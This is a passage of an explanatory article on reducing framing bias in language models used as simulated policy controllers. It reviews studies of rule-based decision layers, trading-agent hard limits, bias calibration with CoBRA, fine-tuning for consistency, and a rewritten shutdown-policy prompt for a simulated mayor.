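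Lowering the temperature made the games more alike, with scores ranging from about 1 to 5 instead of 1 to 12. But if a frame changes which action is most likely, a low temperature makes the model choose that action more often. The temperature setting also isn't available for GPT-5 nano, the model that plays the mayor. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is weak evidence for that conclusion.

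### The model diagnoses and a rule decides

Another approach is to stop the model from choosing the action. Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, tested this in a simulated care home where 30 elderly residents become more or less lonely over 200 days. The home can hold social events and send visitors to residents whose loneliness is above a threshold. Under the researchers' design, each weekly review works as follows:

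1. Llama 3 8B reads about each resident whose loneliness exceeds 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, usually 8 to 12 people. It rates that person's risk and how urgently they need events and visits.
2. A program averages the ratings.
3. If the average priority for visits is above 0.75, a fixed rule raises the chance of a visit by 5 percentage points, up to 50%, and lowers the loneliness threshold for visits by 0.02, down to 0.4. A similar rule can make social events more intensive.

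The researchers compared this with four alternatives on the same four random starting networks of residents.

| Who sets the policy | Mean loneliness on the last day |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no intervention) | 0.717 |
| The model, which chooses the settings directly | 0.687 |
| A simple switch that uses the model's diagnosis | 0.680 |
| Nobody (settings stay constant) | 0.674 |
| The fixed rule, which uses the model's diagnosis | 0.607 |

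Loneliness was 11.7% lower under the fixed rule than under the model's control. Zhong and colleagues credit the rule's small, consistent steps, since the model's settings went up and down. A simpler explanation is that the rule can only increase support, and it ended every run with visits at their most generous settings. The constant policy kept the chance of a visit at 30% and the threshold at 0.6 throughout. A constant policy at the generous settings might have done just as well with no diagnosis, but the researchers didn't test one. The results also included no penalty for visits, so more of them could only look better.

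The study tested one small model and didn't vary the framing, so it isn't direct evidence about framing bias. Its design is still attractive because the operator's attitude to risk is written into the rule, where anyone can read it, and doesn't have to appear in the diagnosing model's prompt. A council that wanted bolder reopening could change a number in the rule without changing the prompt.

Framing can still affect the decision through the diagnosis. If other wording in the prompt raised the average priority from 0.74 to 0.76, the rule would send more visitors. This is a realistic concern, because the code reviewers tested by Kudum and colleagues changed their risk estimates when only the stakes changed. Someone also has to write a good rule, which is the hard part of many policy problems.

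Operators can also divide decisions between the model and conventional rules in other ways. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), the model supplies an intention to trade and conventional rules set the price. Another option is to let the model choose the action and have a program enforce limits on it. Barton and colleagues recommend this after stated liquidation distances did not restrain their trading agents.

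*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) gives evidence for hard limits from a simulated market in which many agents react to the same bad news. The agents deepened a crash by at least 3.5 percentage points in all 15 settings. Safeguards in the trading software, including hard limits, kept the fall within 1.1 points of the fall without agents. Hard limits cap the damage a bias can do, but they don't remove the bias. Varying the system prompts was much less reliable. 400 agents with a single shared prompt never turned a wave of selling into a crash, but 400 agents with five investor personas, one of them a conservative retiree, did so in every run.

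### Calibrating a model by repeated measurement

The operator can also adjust the model until it shows a chosen amount of bias. Liu and colleagues built CoBRA for social scientists who want simulated people with realistic biases. The user sets a target, such as a framing effect of 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4. CoBRA gives the model questions adapted from classic experiments, including Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, and calculates the model's bias score from the probabilities of five possible answers. If the score misses the target, CoBRA adjusts the model and measures again.

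Numerical instructions (such as to act with 40% of a bias), activation steering and weight changes can each adjust how strongly a model shows a bias. Numerical instructions covered the widest range but were the least precise, moving the score by an average of 0.18 from one setting to the next, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the other methods. Settings calibrated on a question about insurance produced nearly the same ranking of bias on the disease problem, which suggests the adjustment wasn't specific to one text.

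The target for a policy controller would be indifference to wording. This is presumably a score near 2 on the framing questions, since the answers run from a strong preference for the positive wording to a strong preference for the negative one. CoBRA controls one bias at a time, and users of closed commercial models can only adjust the prompt. Its scores come mainly from questionnaires, so a good score doesn't guarantee unbiased shutdown decisions.

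The same loop would work with better measurements. An operator could compare the mayor's decisions on saved weekly texts under two equivalent wordings, revise the prompt, and repeat the comparison on new texts. Each round should also change the stated cost of an infection, because otherwise the process could end with the rigid mayor.

Hwang and colleagues change the model's internals more directly. They add a sentence about relying on core values, steer activations towards the model's own account of its values, and remove components that respond to time horizons and vivid language. This lowered the share of changed decisions from 28.6% to 13.2% for Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% for Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% for Qwen. However, a model acting as mayor should follow the council's values rather than its own, and removing its sensitivity to time might make it slow to react to a real emergency.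 The study doesn't test for either problem.

### Training for consistency

Yamin and colleagues first asked each model for the probability of an event without mentioning costs, and averaged five answers. They then showed the model the same case with costs, and trained it to keep the averaged probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. This teaches the model to separate how likely an event is from how much it matters, but it doesn't correct a poor forecast.

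This approach comes closest to the aim because the study varies both the costs and how they are presented. When the training examples included a calculation, three of the models chose wrongly in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar presentations. In the version with immediate answers, the shift in stated probabilities beyond ordinary noise fell from 0.16–0.24 to 0.02–0.12.

When the researchers held back whole types of presentation from training, such as all those involving a bet or a trade, models that answered immediately still chose wrongly on those types 16% to 43% of the time. Three of the models trained to calculate did worse on them than they had without training, when simply asked to reason. Training a model on a few wordings of the mayor's objective might therefore not prevent framing bias when she words it in a new way.

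Training worked better for spotting missing costs. A model trained for that task identified what was missing, if anything, in 85% to 99.7% of cases. Yamin and colleagues got their best overall results by having this model pass only complete problems to a second model, which made the decision. Each round of training can run on a single data-centre graphics processor, but the operator needs access to the model's weights and must prepare the training examples.

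Training on a task can also reduce sensitivity to wording, even when consistency isn't the goal. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained Qwen3 models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then tested them with ten new wordings of the task. The table shows the standard deviation of the models' ranking scores across these wordings.

| Model size | Before training | After training with a short instruction | After training with a detailed instruction |
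|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

The two smaller models clearly became more stable after training. The largest was already fairly stable, and its change under each of the two training instructions is indistinguishable from zero, although the difference between those two changes is distinguishable from zero. In a separate test on product searches, the spread grew after training when the model wrote out its answer, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two allowed answers. An operator therefore has to measure sensitivity in the reply format the controller will use.

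These are also spreads in overall scores, so a model could make different mistakes under each wording and still look stable. All ten wordings described the same task, so the results don't show whether a trained model would still respond to a real change in its instructions.

### Rewriting the aggressive prompt

The invented aggressive prompt told the mayor to "push hard to reopen every business" and accept more risk of infection to do it. It doesn't state how much more risk, or what a week of closed businesses is worth. A rewritten version might be:

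> Each week, set the shutdown level for a city of one million people. Choose the level with the lowest expected total cost from now to the end of the year. Each infection costs $500, and each percentage point of shutdown costs $50,000 a week. These costs already reflect the council's attitude to risk, and nothing else in this prompt changes them. Keep the level between 0% and 80%, and change it by at most 20 points a week. If last week's cases exceeded 2,000, choose at least 70%, even if this takes a larger change. Compare the expected costs of several levels before you choose one. If a cost or case figure is missing, say which one and don't choose a level.

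The council now expresses its enthusiasm for reopening as an exchange rate, in which one point of shutdown for a week is as bad as 100 infections. A more cautious council could set the cost of an infection at $2,000 without changing any other wording, which would lower the rate to 25 infections. The limit of 2,000 cases separately reflects how much the council fears a rare disaster that the average cost might understate.

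Writing down the numbers can also show that the council doesn't want what it asked for. If residents take no precautions of their own and the city stays open all year, the simulated epidemic infects about 80% of them, at a cost of about $400 million. A 70% shutdown in each of the mayor's 48 weeks costs $168 million and prevents nearly all of those infections. By the council's own figures, the long shutdown is therefore cheaper, and staying open would be cheaper only if an infection cost less than about $210. The old prompt didn't make this conflict explicit, so the model had to resolve it.

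A program outside the model should enforce the limits, replace any forbidden choice with the nearest allowed one, and record the change. If the model's output flags missing information, the program can alert the council and keep last week's level, unless the 2,000-case limit requires a higher one. From a shutdown of 50%, the limit on weekly changes allows any level from 30% to 70%, so two prompt wordings could still produce levels 40 points apart. A persistent bias could take the city from a 60% shutdown to fully open in three weeks if cases stayed below 2,000.

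An optimistic memo elsewhere in the prompt could still lower the mayor's forecast, and she would then minimise the wrong expected cost. This is why the emergency limit uses recorded cases, but it takes effect only after those cases have occurred. The objective also ignores infections after the end of the year, so a mayor who follows it exactly has a reason to reopen too early in December.

Good average results can hide inconsistency. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark that covers law, medicine, finance and simulated robots, found that models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency across wordings. A model acting as mayor could choose correctly in 70% of weeks under each of four wordings, yet never be right under all four in the same week. The council should therefore compare its decisions across wordings week by week, and repeat the comparison whenever the vendor updates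 the model.
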